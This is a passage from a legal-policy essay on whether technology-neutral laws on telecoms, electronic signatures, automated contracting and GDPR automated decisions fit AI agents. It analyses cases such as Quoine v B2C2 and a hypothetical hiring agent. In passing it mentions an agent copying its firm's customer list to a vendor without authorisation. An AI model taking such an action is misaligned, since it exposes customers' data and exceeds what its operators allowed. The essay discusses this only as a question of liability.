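The definition of a service did less well, although the Commission had to review the framework periodically. Skype launched in 2003 and Gmail in 2004, but the Parliament and Council left "conveyance of signals" unchanged when they amended the framework in November 2009. The new definition took effect in December 2020, more than eight years after the German order against Gmail. Regulators lost those years because nobody could say with confidence whether the law applied, not for lack of evidence, since neither Google nor Skype had hidden how its service worked.

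The episode supports part of Ohm's case for laws that lapse when technology changes. A gap in the wording led legislators to debate which duties suited online messaging, and they chose fewer than for telephone calls. But the gap also harmed established telephone companies, which had to compete with firms free of those duties and so had a strong reason to complain. When a similar gap leaves consumers unprotected, there may be no companies with such a reason to complain.

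The rules on radio frequencies had the opposite defect: they named their technology. Some licences reserved frequencies for GSM, and anyone who read one could see the restriction. Kamecke and Körber report that almost every response to a 2006 Commission consultation discussed what neutrality should mean for frequencies. Even after the European Parliament and Council's *Directive 2009/140/EC* (2009) opened most licences, an operator had to ask the regulator before running a 4G network on its old GSM frequencies. The regulator checked whether the switch would disrupt competition and, if necessary, redistributed frequencies among the operators. This correction was also slow, but it did not require a court to identify the outdated wording.

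The EU is revising its telecoms law again. In late October 2026, heise online's *Digital Networks Act* (2026) reported that the European Parliament was still working out its negotiating position on the Commission's proposed Digital Networks Act. The proposal would absorb the EU's separate net neutrality regulation, according to Telecompaper's *Netnod signs joint statement warning of risks*. The Parliament's lead negotiator, Michał Kobosko, wants to add a category for any firm that originates or delivers at least 2 per cent of the internet traffic reaching EU users at peak hours. Loi (2026), in *The Digital Networks Act's Wrong Turn*, repeats the "Trojan Horse" complaint, objecting that Kobosko's draft would push such firms into paying telecoms operators and would extend old telecoms duties to new kinds of company.

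Loi writes for a technology-industry group whose members might have to pay, but she reasonably asks how anyone would measure 2 per cent across a decentralised internet. The threshold is technology-neutral, but it is only as reliable as the measurement behind it. It serves as a proxy for a firm's importance to the network, much as some AI laws use training compute as a proxy for capability.

### When an agent takes over the function

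Legislators can repeat the "conveyance of signals" mistake with AI agents whenever they attach a duty to the layer that currently performs a function. Suppose a law requires any service that displays a ranked list of products to mark those that sellers have paid to promote. The wording is neutral, since it applies equally to a search engine, an online shop and a phone app. But the duty attaches to the displayed list, and an agent that picks one product and buys it doesn't display one. A seller could pay the agent's provider for preferential treatment, and the law would not require anyone to tell the buyer.

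A duty on anyone who "selects or ranks products for a buyer" would cover both the search engine and the agent. The EU made this kind of repair in 2018, but it is much easier to make when a law is first drafted. The problem is hard to notice at that stage, because "display" seems as natural a word for online shopping today as "conveyance" did for email in 2002.

Even a functional definition can contain an assumption of this kind. Recital 17 of the Code limits interpersonal communications to exchanges that involve natural persons, and excludes exchanges between machines. If the website agent emails a vendor's sales staff, the email service is still covered because there is a person on one side. But a messaging service built only for agents to negotiate with one another would probably not count as an interpersonal communications service. Unless the company providing it also carried the signals,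 it might have no telecoms duty to keep the service secure, even though businesses would be using it to exchange the same offers and prices they now send by email.

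## E-commerce: from electronic signatures to contracts made by software

In the 1990s many laws still required a signature on paper, and legislators had to decide what would count as a signature on a computer. Utah prescribed one cryptographic method, while the United Nations and most US states chose wording that any method could satisfy. Both kinds of law served the same purpose and were in force in the same years, so comparing them is as close as this field comes to a natural experiment.

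### Utah's Digital Signature Act

Utah's Act of 1995 was the first comprehensive statute of its kind in the world, according to Deseret News' *Utah law making digital waves around world*. It relied on public key cryptography, in which the signer signs a document with a private key and publishes a matching public key. Anyone can use the public key to check that the signature came from the private key and that nobody has altered the document since. A state-regulated certification authority vouched for the identity of the key's owner.

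Some critics objected to the choice of a single method. FindLaw's *Public Key Infrastructures and "Digital Signature" Legislation* reports that supporters of biometric methods thought it foolish to write one technique into law when biometrics could achieve many of the same goals. A few companies also held the patents needed to use public key cryptography.

The Utah Legislature's *Amendments to Digital Signature Act* (2000) let a government agency choose whether to serve as a certification authority, which the Act had previously required it to do. The state repealed the Act in 2006. According to the National Notary Association's *UT Senate Bill 20*, it did so because the technology never caught on in the state and national legislation had meanwhile adopted technology neutrality. Other parts of Utah's law referred to the Act by then, so the repeal bill, the Utah Legislature's *S.B. 20*, also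 amended twelve other sections of the state code, including rules on company filings, notaries and controlled drugs.

The Act probably failed because Utah's legislators misjudged demand for its technology, as people making everyday deals did not need such strong proof of identity. The technology itself, public key cryptography, did not become obsolete and now protects ordinary web traffic. Federal law, however, complicates the comparison with technology-neutral laws. The federal E-SIGN Act of 2000, as set out in the US Code (2018), bars states from writing alternative signature rules that require a specific technology or give it greater legal effect. Utah's Act therefore had only about five years to succeed before Congress passed this restriction.

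### Functional equivalence

The alternative to Utah's approach is to identify the purpose of a paper formality and accept electronic methods that serve it. UNCITRAL, the UN body that drafts model trade laws for countries to adopt, did this in its 1996 Model Law on Electronic Commerce. The *Guide to Enactment of the UNCITRAL Model Law on Electronic Commerce* calls this the "functional-equivalent" approach. Paper lets people consult the terms later, so an electronic record counts as writing if it remains accessible for later use. A signature identifies the signer and shows approval, so any method counts as a signature if it does both reliably enough for the circumstances.

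In the United States, the same idea underlies the National Conference of Commissioners on Uniform State Laws' *Uniform Electronic Transactions Act* (UETA, 1999). Under UETA, a signature can be any "sound, symbol, or process" that a person adopts with the intent to sign. The official comments give as examples a name at the end of an email, a voice on an answering machine and a click on "I agree". Every state except New York has adopted UETA, according to Proskauer's *Contract Law in the Age of Agentic AI*. Slaw's *Commonwealth Model Law on Digital Trade* reports that the 1996 Model Law has spread to more than 100 jurisdictions.

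This flexibility makes the law less certain, as Koops would predict. Utah's Act specified exactly how a business could produce a signature that a court would accept. Under UETA, a business can use any kind of proof to show that a signature came from a particular person, but it has no guarantee that the proof will be enough.

The EU tried to offer both flexibility and certainty through two tiers, first in a 1999 directive and then in the 2014 regulation that replaced it, known as eIDAS. In the lower tier, a court may not reject a signature merely because it is electronic. In the upper tier, a "qualified" signature has the same legal effect as a handwritten one, but the signer needs a secure device and a certificate from a supervised provider. A shop can therefore accept a typed name and risk a dispute, while a bank that wants more certainty can require a qualified signature.

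In *On technology neutral policies for e-identity*, Whitley argues that neutral laws on identity and signatures work badly when technology changes abruptly. One of his examples is zero-knowledge systems, which can let a person prove a single fact, such as being over 18, without revealing who they are. A law that requires a signature to identify the signer does not obviously accommodate a method designed to keep the signer anonymous.

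AI agents make it harder for a signature to serve its other function, showing approval. When an agent clicks "I agree", the click may identify the firm whose account it uses, but perhaps nobody at the firm has seen what the agent agreed to.

### Electronic agents in the older rules

The Uniform Electronic Transactions Act (UETA) of 1999 covers contracts made by software. It defines an "electronic agent" as a program or other automated means used "independently to initiate an action" or to respond, without review by an individual. Its drafters had simple systems in mind, such as an online bookshop or a carmaker's computer that orders parts when stocks run low. But the comments to the Act also say that AI might one day let software act "autonomously, and not just automatically", and that courts could then read the definition accordingly.

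Under section 14, two electronic agents can form a contract even if no individual knew what the agents were doing. The comments say that the necessary intention comes from the programming and use of the machine. Section 9 attributes an electronic record to a person if it was that person's act. The comments extend this to the acts of the person's software, which they describe as a tool with no will of its own. E-SIGN is more cautious, providing that a contract is not invalid solely because an electronic agent helped to make it, provided that the agent's action is "legally attributable" to the person it would bind. It leaves other law to decide when that is so.

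Article 12 of the UN's 2005 convention on electronic contracts similarly provides that a contract made by automated systems is not invalid merely because no person reviewed each of their actions.

These provisions apply to software that acts without human review, however it works, so they are both capability-specific and technology-neutral. Their neutrality is probably why a definition from 1999 covers the agents on Amazon's marketplace without amendment.

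The rules on errors have aged less well. Section 10 of UETA lets an individual cancel if she makes an error while dealing with another party's software and the software gave her no chance to prevent or correct it. She must give prompt notice, return what she received and not have benefited from it. A bill in NSW Parliament contained a similar right to withdraw an input error. The protection makes sense because a human seller might query a strange order before shipping it, but a machine may not.

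But UETA protects individuals only from errors they make themselves. If a shopper types 10 instead of 1 and the website offers no chance to correct it, she can cancel. If her AI assistant enters the 10, this is a "system error" under the comments, and the ordinary law of mistake usually applies. The drafters imagined a consumer dealing with a company's machine and did not provide for a consumer who uses a machine of her own.

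### The 2024 Model Law

UNCITRAL returned to the subject with its Model Law on Automated Contracting, which the UN General Assembly recommended to all states in December 2024. It has no legal force until a state enacts it.

In its guide to the law, UNCITRAL (2025) explains that earlier texts were based on the assumption that each party programmed or operated its own system, or had someone do so on its behalf. Companies now often use systems run by outsiders, over which they have little control. Article 7 therefore attributes an action to "the person who uses the system for that purpose", unless the parties have agreed on another procedure. Relevant factors include who deployed the system, who controlled its settings and who benefited. An unexpected result does not by itself prevent an action from being attributed to the user.

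The drafters also gave up functional equivalence, because a contract made by machines does not always have a clear counterpart on paper. They considered a rule for deciding what a party knew or intended when its software acted. One suggestion was to look at how the system was designed and the circumstances in which it was put into operation. In the end they left the question to judges, because legal requirements and circumstances vary so much.

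Article 8, which states may choose whether to enact, deals with unexpected actions by automated systems. It prevents the other party from relying on an action if the system's user could not reasonably have expected it and the other party knew, or should have known, that the user did not expect it. UNCITRAL admits that this rule is "medium-specific", since it does not apply to contracts that people make themselves. The commission normally tries to avoid having one contract law for people and another for machines. Views expressed in its discussions were that Article 8 was unnecessary and might interfere with national law, but also that some countries could find it useful. The project therefore offered a special rule for one problem that agents create, despite its commitment to neutrality.

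### When an agent orders 10,000 instead of 100

Suppose a café chain tells its AI agent to buy 100 mugs at $5 each. The agent orders 10,000 from a wholesaler's website, and the wholesaler's software accepts. The chain expected to pay $500 but receives a bill for $50,000.

Under UETA, the software can form the contract and the order counts as the chain's own. Section 10 lets the chain avoid the order only if the two firms had agreed on a security procedure that would have caught the error, and the chain followed it but the wholesaler did not. The comments discuss a similar case, in which a buyer's computer changes an order for 100 widgets to one for 1,000. Without an agreed procedure, the general law of mistake applies.

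In the United States, when only one party made a mistake, that party can sometimes cancel the contract if the other side had reason to know of the mistake, or if enforcing the contract would be unconscionable. It cannot cancel if it bore the risk of the mistake. These rules are hard to apply to agents because the law treats a mistake as a false belief about existing facts. The chain's manager believed that the agent would order 100 mugs, which looks more like a bad prediction, and courts do not generally excuse those. Nobody at the chain had any belief about the actual order. A judge might also decide that a company accepts the risk when it lets software buy without supervision.

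The 2024 Model Law likewise attributes the order to the chain. In a state that has enacted Article 8, however, the court considers what each side could have expected, and needn't find that anyone held a mistaken belief. If the chain has bought 100 mugs a month for two years, an order for 10,000 should make the wholesaler suspicious. If the chain were a new customer, the same order might suggest only that the chain is growing.

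Agency law would approach the order differently. Suppose a human clerk had placed it. She had *actual authority* to buy 100 mugs because the chain told her to buy that many. She might still have had *apparent authority* to buy 10,000 if the chain's conduct led the wholesaler to reasonably believe that she could. Giving her the title of purchasing manager might be enough. If she had neither kind of authority, the chain would owe nothing unless it later approved the order, for example by keeping all the mugs. The clerk also owes duties to the chain, her "principal" in legal terms, which could sue her for ignoring its instructions. If she had no authority of either kind, the wholesaler could sue her for claiming that she did.

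The table compares the likely results if a court applied those principles to software.

| Situation | UETA and US mistake law | Model Law with Article 8 | Agency law |
|---|---|---|---|
| The wholesaler has no reason to suspect an error | The chain must normally pay | The chain must pay | The chain must pay only if its own conduct made the agent seem authorised |
| The order is obviously out of character | The chain may be able to cancel | The wholesaler cannot rely on the order | The chain need not pay |
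| The order is obviously out of character, but the chain knew that its agent made such errors | The chain may have to pay, because it took the risk | The chain may have to pay, because it could have expected the error | The chain need not pay |

In the first situation, UETA and the Model Law bind the chain to the order by default, while agency law requires the wholesaler to show that the agent had authority. Binding the chain by default seems better for software because the chain chose the agent and could have capped its spending, while the wholesaler could not see the agent's instructions.

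The third situation exposes a weakness in Article 8. The wholesaler can see that something has gone wrong and could easily ask about it, but it may still be able to enforce the order because the chain's agent was known to be unreliable. As people learn more about how agents fail, deployers will find it harder to argue that they could not have expected a failure, and Article 8 will protect fewer of them. A court could limit the problem by asking whether the chain should have expected this particular order, rather than errors in general.

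### Quoine and Moffatt

The leading case on mistakes between trading programs is *Quoine v B2C2*, which Singapore's Court of Appeal decided in 2020. Quoine ran a cryptocurrency exchange. In April 2017 a fault cut its software off from outside market prices, and the exchange ran short of orders. Its platform then closed the positions of some customers who had traded with borrowed money. B2C2's program sold those customers ether, a cryptocurrency, for bitcoin at about 250 times the market price. Quoine reversed the trades the next day, and B2C2 sued.

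Quoine argued that the contracts were void because the customers had made a mistake and B2C2 knew it. Nobody at B2C2 knew about the trades when they happened, so the court had to decide whose knowledge counted. The programs were deterministic: the same inputs always produced the same output. The majority therefore asked what the programmer knew from when he wrote the program until the trades took place. He had set the extreme price as a fallback in case the exchange had too few orders. The court found that he had not done so to exploit other traders' mistakes, and B2C2 won its claim for breach of contract.

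Lord Mance, dissenting, would have asked what an honest and reasonable trader would have thought on learning of the trades. He concluded that such a trader would have recognised a serious error at once.

The majority's test is hard to apply to an AI agent. The company that trained the model knows nothing about the mugs, and the deployer may have written only one line of instructions. Unlike B2C2's programmer, neither chose a price or quantity in advance. The trial judge had accepted that the law might need to develop for AI that could be said to have a mind of its own. Lord Mance's approach is easier to apply because it doesn't depend on finding a person who anticipated the transaction, and the second condition of Article 8 resembles it. However, Article 8 might not have changed the result, because Quoine's terms said that completed orders were irreversible, and the parties' agreement overrides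 Article 8.

In *Moffatt v Air Canada* (2024), the airline's chatbot told Jake Moffatt, whose grandmother had died, that he could buy a ticket and claim a bereavement discount afterwards. The airline's policy, on another page of its website, did not allow this. A small-claims tribunal in British Columbia rejected the suggestion that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions. It held that the airline had failed to take reasonable care to make the chatbot accurate, and ordered Air Canada to pay C$650.88 in damages, plus interest and fees.

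The tribunal needed no special rule for AI, which supports relying on general law. But the decision does not bind other courts, and the chatbot had only supplied information, without negotiating anything or spending anyone's money. Moffatt also had a screenshot of the conversation, whereas a customer whose own agent had dealt with the airline's agent might have had to ask two technology companies for logs. UNCITRAL considered adding a duty to disclose information about automated systems, but left the matter to other laws. UNCITRAL acknowledges in its guide that the parties may not have access to this information when an outside company provides the system.

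Courts have said little so far about contracts that AI agents make. *Are Contracts Made by AI Agents Legally Enforceable?* (Hoppe, August 2026) says a court "will eventually decide" whether such an agreement can bind a business. Amazon sued the AI company Perplexity in 2025 over its shopping agent, but the case is about access to Amazon's website, not the validity of the agent's purchases.

Agency law can also matter in employment cases. In *Mobley v Workday*, a federal court in California held in 2024 that a company supplying software to screen job applicants could be an agent of the employers who used it. In May 2025 the court let the age-discrimination claim proceed on behalf of a group of applicants. The agent in that case was the company, which has money and can appear in court, rather than the software it used to do the work.

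### Whether software can be an agent in law

Some writers want to apply agency law to the software itself. In Hyperdimensional's *A Legal Framework for AI Agents*, Dean Ball argues that nobody can design a complete legal framework for AI agents in advance, and that judges should adapt agency law as disputes arise. Users would be responsible for what their agents do, as they are for other tools, unless an agent "wildly violates" the scope of its work. A court would determine that scope from the user's prompts, the developer's instructions to the model and the user agreement.

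This argument applies Dickinson's case for the common law to agents, and it has some support in legal scholarship. Kolt cites Matthew Scherer, who points out that agency law already deals with agents who use their own discretion and even disobey their principals. Rules designed for tools offer less guidance on disobedience, because tools do not disobey.

By contrast, the *Restatement (Third) of Agency*, the main American summary of agency law, says that a computer program cannot be a principal or an agent, and that "at present" programs are instruments of the people who use them, according to Kolt. Kolt notes that "at present" leaves room for change, and that the *Restatement* cites only one article for its position and none of the earlier scholarship against it. Samir Chopra and Laurence White suggest a middle position, that the case for applying agency law to systems grows stronger as they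 become more autonomous.

Simon Chesterman makes a more damaging objection, which Kolt also records. A principal is generally not liable when an agent exceeds both its actual and its apparent authority. The outsider can then sue a human agent, but software has no money and cannot be a defendant. Agency law would therefore not help the outsider when an AI system had gone furthest beyond its instructions. Ball's exception has this problem. An order 100 times too large could well count as a wild violation, and the café chain might then owe nothing. Ball suggests that the developer may sometimes be liable, but he does not explain what the wholesaler could claim from a company with which it has no contract.

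Kolt uses agency law to analyse the problems of AI agents but does not argue that courts should apply it to them directly. Besides his doubts about incentives and monitoring, he sees a problem with enforcement. The threat of dismissal or a lawsuit gives a clerk a reason to obey, but it is unclear what sanction would do the same for a program.

These differences are reasons not to give software the duties of a human agent. They are much less of an obstacle to borrowing the idea of apparent authority, which depends on what the principal leads outsiders to believe. A court could hold the café chain to orders within the limits the chain had shown the wholesaler, without deciding that the software was legally an agent.

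Businesses can already arrange something similar by contract, since Article 7 gives effect to a procedure that the parties agree on. For example, the chain's agent could present a spending limit, and the wholesaler's system could refuse any order above it. The wholesaler would need to know that the limit came from the chain and that nobody had altered it. Public key cryptography, which Utah once prescribed for signatures, is well suited to checking both.

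## Data protection: controllers, personal data and the right against automated decisions

When the website agent copied its firm's customer list to a vendor, it brought the firm under the GDPR. The law has applied in the EU since 2018, and the UK kept its own version after Brexit. Under Recital 15, the protection of people should be "technologically neutral" and should not depend on the techniques used, so that no one can evade the law by changing technique.

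The definitions are broad. Personal data are any information about an identifiable person, and processing is any operation on those data, from collecting to erasing them. The customer list is personal data and copying it is processing, whether a clerk or an agent made the copy.

These definitions have already outlasted several technologies. The GDPR took them largely from a 1995 directive, which predates Google. In 2014 the Court of Justice of the EU applied that directive to Google's search engine, after a Spaniard complained that a search for his name still led to a 1998 newspaper notice about the forced sale of his property. Google argued that it did not know which of the pages it indexed contained personal data. The court held it responsible anyway, because Google had decided what its search engine was for and how it worked. A firm whose agent collects personal data without anyone's knowledge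 could try the same argument, but this ruling suggests it would fail.

When the EU adopted the GDPR two years after the ruling, it kept the wording, knowing that it covered search engines. This answers an objection Ohm might raise, that no legislature had debated search engines in 1995. Regulators have since applied the GDPR to AI models. For example, Italy's data protection authority used it to block ChatGPT temporarily in 2023, without needing a law on AI.

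The EU's rule on cookies is much narrower. Under the ePrivacy Directive, a company generally needs consent before it stores or reads information on a user's device. The article is neutral in form because it doesn't mention cookies, but it regulates a technical operation rather than the tracking that worried legislators. A website may need consent for a cookie that only counts visitors, while a company that builds a detailed profile from records on its own servers may not need it under this rule. The phrase "conveyance of signals" had the same weakness in telecoms law.

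Advertising in chatbots could widen the gap. The UK's data protection regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), examined such advertising in *AdTech 3.0* (November 2026). According to the ICO, the UK's cookie rules still apply wherever an advertiser uses storage on a device. But a chatbot can infer from what a user types that she is ill or short of money. If the company reads nothing else from her phone, the cookie rules may add little protection, whereas the GDPR covers the inference.

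### Who is the controller?

The GDPR places most duties on the controller, who determines the "purposes and means" of the processing. The ICO's *Generative AI fifth call for evidence* describes controllers as the main decision makers. Organisations that make these decisions together are joint controllers, and a processor handles data on a controller's behalf. An AI agent can't be any of these, because the definitions cover only people, companies, public authorities and similar bodies.

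An agent can make choices that the law expects a controller to make. European regulators divide the "means" of processing into essential ones, such as which data to use and about whom, and non-essential technical ones, such as which software to run. A processor may choose the technical means, but the controller must choose the essential ones. If a firm tells its agent to "find good candidates", the agent may decide which websites to read and whose details to keep, perhaps without any person having chosen either.

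The firm is still likely to be the controller. In 2018 the Court of Justice held that the Jehovah's Witnesses community in Finland could be a controller jointly with members who took notes on the people they visited, because it organised and encouraged their preaching. This applied even if the community never saw the notes and gave no written instructions about them. A firm that gives an agent a goal, a budget and access to its files has usually done more than the community did. The JD Supra article *The Future Of Agentic AI And Its Data Protection Implications* quotes the ICO's view that AI agency "does not mean the removal of human, and therefore organisational, responsibility".

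Dividing responsibility between companies is more difficult. A developer that runs the model for a deployer will often be a processor, but if it keeps the deployer's data to train its next model, it becomes a controller for that training. The Court of Justice made a similar division in 2019 for a shop that had put Facebook's "Like" button on its website. The shop was jointly responsible for collecting visitors' data and sending it to Facebook, but not for what Facebook did with it later.

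This approach works if someone can separate the operations and identify the company behind each. A firm must also have a contract with every processor on matters such as security and confidentiality. That requirement assumes the firm picks its suppliers before it gives them data. The website agent picked the vendor, accepted its standard terms and sent it the list within one task. Even if those terms included everything the GDPR requires, nobody at the firm had checked whether the vendor could keep the data safe.

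The lack of a human decision wouldn't excuse the firm, because the disclosure can be unlawful whether or not anyone intended it. To impose a fine, an EU regulator must show that the controller acted intentionally or negligently, but the Court of Justice held in a 2023 case about the landlord Deutsche Wohnen that a company's managers need not have known about the breach. A regulator could ask why an agent building a website had access to the customer list. That is easier to answer than the question in *Quoine v B2C2*, where the court had to work out what a programmer knew about trades his software would make.

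The UK government is less sure that the roles will continue to work. In *Data regulation in the age of AI and other data‑intensive technologies* (July to September 2026), a call for evidence, it asked whether the definitions of controller and processor would remain "fit-for-purpose" and how organisations define, control and record the authority they delegate to agents. It listed more guidance, targeted changes and "more fundamental reform" as possible outcomes.

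### The right against automated decisions

Article 22 is the least technology-neutral part of the GDPR, because it applies only when a system makes a decision without a person. It gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if the decision has legal effects for them or affects them in a similarly significant way. The system doesn't have to use AI or a complex algorithm, according to the ICO's *What is ADM?*, part of its draft guidance on automated decision-making (ADM).

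The right therefore has three conditions:

- There must be a *decision* about the person. Working out someone's age from a date of birth is processing, but it decides nothing until somebody uses the result.
- The decision must be based *solely* on automated processing. A person who merely signs off the computer's answer does not change this. In 2023 an appeal court in Amsterdam found that Uber had dismissed drivers by automated means, because its staff's part in the process was little more than symbolic.
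- The effect must be *legal or similarly significant*. Cancelling a contract has a legal effect. The GDPR's recitals give online recruitment without human intervention and the automatic refusal of credit as examples of significant decisions.

The EU version allows such decisions only when they are necessary for a contract with the person, when a law authorises them, or when the person explicitly consents. If the controller relies on a contract or consent, the person can still ask for human intervention, give her view and contest the result. Stricter limits apply to special category data, such as information about health, religion or ethnic origin.

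Employers struggle to use these exceptions. A jobseeker may not be free to refuse consent if she fears losing her chance of a job. European regulators accepted in 2018 that automated sifting might be necessary for a contract if a popular employer received tens of thousands of applications, but few employers receive so many.

The 2023 *SCHUFA* ruling (C-634/21) dealt with decisions split between two companies. SCHUFA, a German credit agency, calculates the probability that a person will repay a debt. A bank refused a woman a loan after SCHUFA gave it negative information about her. When she asked SCHUFA how it had calculated her score, it explained the method in general terms but withheld the weights as a trade secret. SCHUFA argued that it had only supplied a number and that the bank had made the decision.

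The Court of Justice held that calculating the score was an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. The German court had found that a low score led to refusal in almost all cases. If only the bank's refusal had counted as the decision, the applicant would have had no way to require an explanation of her score, since the bank did not know how SCHUFA had calculated it and SCHUFA would have had no duty to tell her. The ruling placed that duty on SCHUFA, whose system had largely determined the outcome.

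In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (C-203/22), decided in February 2025, a mobile phone company had refused a woman a contract costing €10 a month because an automated assessment found her a poor credit risk. The court held that the GDPR entitled her to an explanation of the procedure and principles "actually applied" to her data. A complex formula would not be enough, because she could not understand it. It might be enough to tell her how far different personal data would have changed the result. If the company claimed a trade secret, it would have to show the material to a regulator or court, which would weigh the company's interests against hers.

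Both cases involved a fairly stable scoring system that produced an identifiable number. An agent can produce hundreds of intermediate results in a single task, and it may take different steps the next time.

### A hiring agent, step by step

Suppose a retailer receives 600 applications for call-centre jobs. Its agent searches the web for more information about the applicants and filters out 350 of them. It ranks the other 250, finds interview times for the top 30 and emails rejections to everyone else. A manager sees the list of 30 and clicks "approve". Nannini and colleagues describe a similar recruitment agent, which would fall under article 22 and the EU AI Act's duties for high-risk systems.

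The table shows how the law might treat each step. The answers depend on details such as what the manager reads before approving the list.

| Step | Is there a decision about an applicant? | Is human involvement meaningful? | What could the retailer explain? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Search | Usually not yet | No one is involved | Which pages the agent read, if it kept a log |
| Filter | Yes, for each person removed | Only if someone reviews the removals | A fixed rule easily, a judgment about "relevant experience" less so |
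| Rank | Yes, if a low rank nearly always leads to rejection | Only if the manager considers low-ranked applicants too | How a different application would have changed the rank |
| Schedule | Rarely, unless missing a slot ends the application | No one is involved | The times offered and the deadline |
| Reject | Yes, unless an earlier step had settled it | Only if someone could have changed the result first | Whatever the records of the earlier steps show |
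| Approve | Yes, for the 30 on the list | Yes, if the manager weighs each application | The manager's own reasons |

The search rejects nobody, but it can affect later decisions. If the agent finds an applicant's old post about her depression, it has obtained health data that the retailer never asked for. The stricter limits on special category data would apply to any later decision that draws on the post. The retailer might not discover this unless the log recorded both what the agent read and what it used in the ranking.

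Some filters fall outside the right. Inside Privacy's *UK ICO consults on draft automated decision making guidance* reports that the draft excludes systems that only apply rules already set by a human, such as declining a type of payment card. The exclusion could also cover a work permit requirement. But if the retailer tells the agent to remove people without "relevant experience", the agent has to decide whether two years in a pub counts. The ICO also considers that a manager's help in designing a scoring system is not meaningful involvement in the scores the system later gives to individuals. These positions are consistent only if the exclusion is limited to rules that leave the software nothing to judge, so it often won't cover an instruction written in ordinary language.

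The manager's approval is the retailer's best argument that it did not rely solely on automation. Under the ICO's *Meaningful human involvement*, the question is whether a person can influence the decision before it takes effect, and has the authority, discretion and competence to alter it. It gives the example of a manager whose software marks candidates red, amber or green. She is trained to review all the scores, but she concentrates on the green candidates and only glances at the red ones before rejecting them. In the ICO's view, she has rubber-stamped those rejections, so they are solely automated.

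By that test, the retailer's manager may have been meaningfully involved in choosing the 30 people to interview but not in rejecting the other 570, because she never saw their applications. That would hold even if the agent had waited for her click before sending the emails. To stay outside the automated-decision rules, a retailer would need somebody to consider all 600 applications, which removes much of the reason for using the agent.

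The ICO asks whether a person could have changed the result before it took effect. That test can be applied to an applicant's rejection as a whole, whether the filter or the ranking ruled her out. This suits agents better than looking for the one step where a decision occurred. *SCHUFA* supports this reading, because the court treated "decision" as a broad term that can include several acts. However, that case concerned a score passed from one company to another, so a court would have to extend its reasoning to steps inside one employer's system.

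Explaining the rejection may be the hardest part. The retailer could ask the model why the applicant ranked 212th, and it would probably write a plausible answer. But nothing guarantees that the answer describes what produced the ranking, and *Dun & Bradstreet* requires an explanation of the principles actually applied. The retailer could instead change one fact in the application, such as the length of her experience, and run the ranking again. It would have to keep the instructions, the web pages and the model version, and repeat the test enough times to separate the effect of the change from random variation.

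Real employers have trouble with much simpler systems. For *Recruitment rewired*, the ICO spoke to more than 30 employers who volunteered to take part between March 2025 and January 2026. Many were probably making solely automated decisions without enough safeguards, although most thought their tools only supported decisions by staff. The ICO did not audit them, so this isn't an estimate of how many employers break the law. *Recruitment rewired* also cites a survey by the background-checking company Zinc, in which 37 per cent of 1,000 recruitment professionals said they automated rejections entirely.

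These findings cast doubt on the official figures. The ICO's *Update to automated decision making guidance* (2026), a draft impact assessment, reports that only 1 per cent of UK businesses handling digitised personal data, and 10 per cent of large ones, reported automated decision-making in 2024. It suggests the figures are low because many systems keep some human involvement. But employers who wrongly call their software "decision support" would also answer no, and they have a reason to use that label because it takes them outside Article 22.

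Applicants are badly placed to correct the label. The ICO's *Here’s what jobseekers need to know about automated recruitment decisions* (2026) reports that people in its focus groups did not always know how employers used AI. A rejected applicant can ask for her data and complain to the regulator, but she first has to suspect that no person read her application.

### Agents that act for the person affected

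The applicant might have an agent too. She could tell it to look for call-centre jobs, fill in the forms and accept an interview. Article 22 was designed for decisions that a bank, employer or public authority makes about someone, and it fits this situation awkwardly.

Suppose a job seeker's agent decides that a job pays too little and does not apply. This may affect her as much as a rejection would, but the agent was following her instructions. If the company that provides the agent controls the processing, article 22 might literally apply to it. The company could then argue that the decision was necessary for its contract with her, or that she had explicitly consented. In practice, she would be protected by being able to see which jobs the agent had skipped and change its instructions, which is closer to a client's control over an adviser than to an appeal against an employer.

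She would probably have no GDPR duties herself, since the regulation exempts purely personal activity. That exemption made sense for records like an address book, but an agent working for one person can collect details about dozens of recruiters and former colleagues. Any duties to them would fall on the agent's provider, if the provider is a controller.

The retailer's duties stay the same when the applicant uses software. If its agent rejects her agent's application, she is still the person affected. But notice of her right to contest the decision may go to an assistant that files it with other routine messages, so she might never read it even though the retailer sent it.

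### How the rules are changing

The UK's Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 replaced article 22 with new rules that apply to decisions made from 5 February 2026. In *Automated decision-making in a post-DUAA world*, Emma Erskine-Fox of the law firm TLT describes the change as a move from "ban-with-exceptions" to "allow-with-safeguards".

The new article 22A in the UK version of *Regulation (EU) 2016/679 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2016) defines a solely automated decision as one with "no meaningful human involvement". Anyone assessing whether involvement is meaningful must consider how far the decision relies on profiling, the use of personal data to evaluate someone. Article 22C requires the controller to tell people about the decisions, let them respond, provide human intervention on request and let them contest the result.

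Before the change, a UK employer needed explicit consent, contractual necessity or legal authority, according to Travers Smith's *UK's data protection reforms take effect*. The ICO's *What is ADM and why are we focusing on it in recruitment?* explains that an employer can now often rely on its "legitimate interests" if it passes a three-part test. The restrictions on special category data remain. The retailer could therefore let its agent reject the 570 applicants, but it would have to tell them and have a person reconsider any case on request.

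Parliament has also let a minister keep the definition current by making regulations, subject to approval by both Houses. These can specify when human involvement counts as meaningful and which effects count as significant. They could, for example, provide that approving a shortlist is not meaningful involvement in rejecting those left off it. The minister can also add safeguards but cannot amend article 22C. This arrangement resembles Koops's suggestion of a broad rule in the statute with details that are easier to change.

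The *Data Protection Act 2018* (2018) sets separate rules for UK police and other law enforcement bodies. These rules use the same test of human involvement but apply only to decisions with adverse effects. An authority may withhold the usual safeguards for reasons such as protecting an investigation, provided that a person reconsiders the decision as soon as reasonably practicable.

The EU may loosen its version too. The European Commission's Digital Omnibus proposals of November 2025 would rewrite article 22 as a list of situations in which solely automated decisions are allowed. The three existing grounds would stay, but a decision could be "necessary" for a contract even if a human could have made it. An employer would no longer have to argue that it had too many applications to read. In July 2026, the UK government still described the package as a proposal. Travers Smith doubts that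 it would bring the EU into line with the UK, so a company hiring in both may need two procedures, or one that meets the stricter rules.

Colorado's SB 26-189 uses a different trigger. *Beyond the Model* (Nair, 2026) reports that the law takes effect on 1 January 2027 and covers technology that "materially influences" consequential decisions in areas such as employment, housing and healthcare. It imposes duties to document and disclose the technology's use. The law does not treat agents as a separate category, but it would probably cover the retailer's ranking even if the manager read every application.

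This trigger seems better for agents than "solely". An employer would gain little by adding a manager to click "approve", because the duties depend on how much the software affected the outcome. But it also makes the law broader, and courts will have to decide how much influence is material. For example, a program that sorts applications by date could influence which ones a tired recruiter reads.

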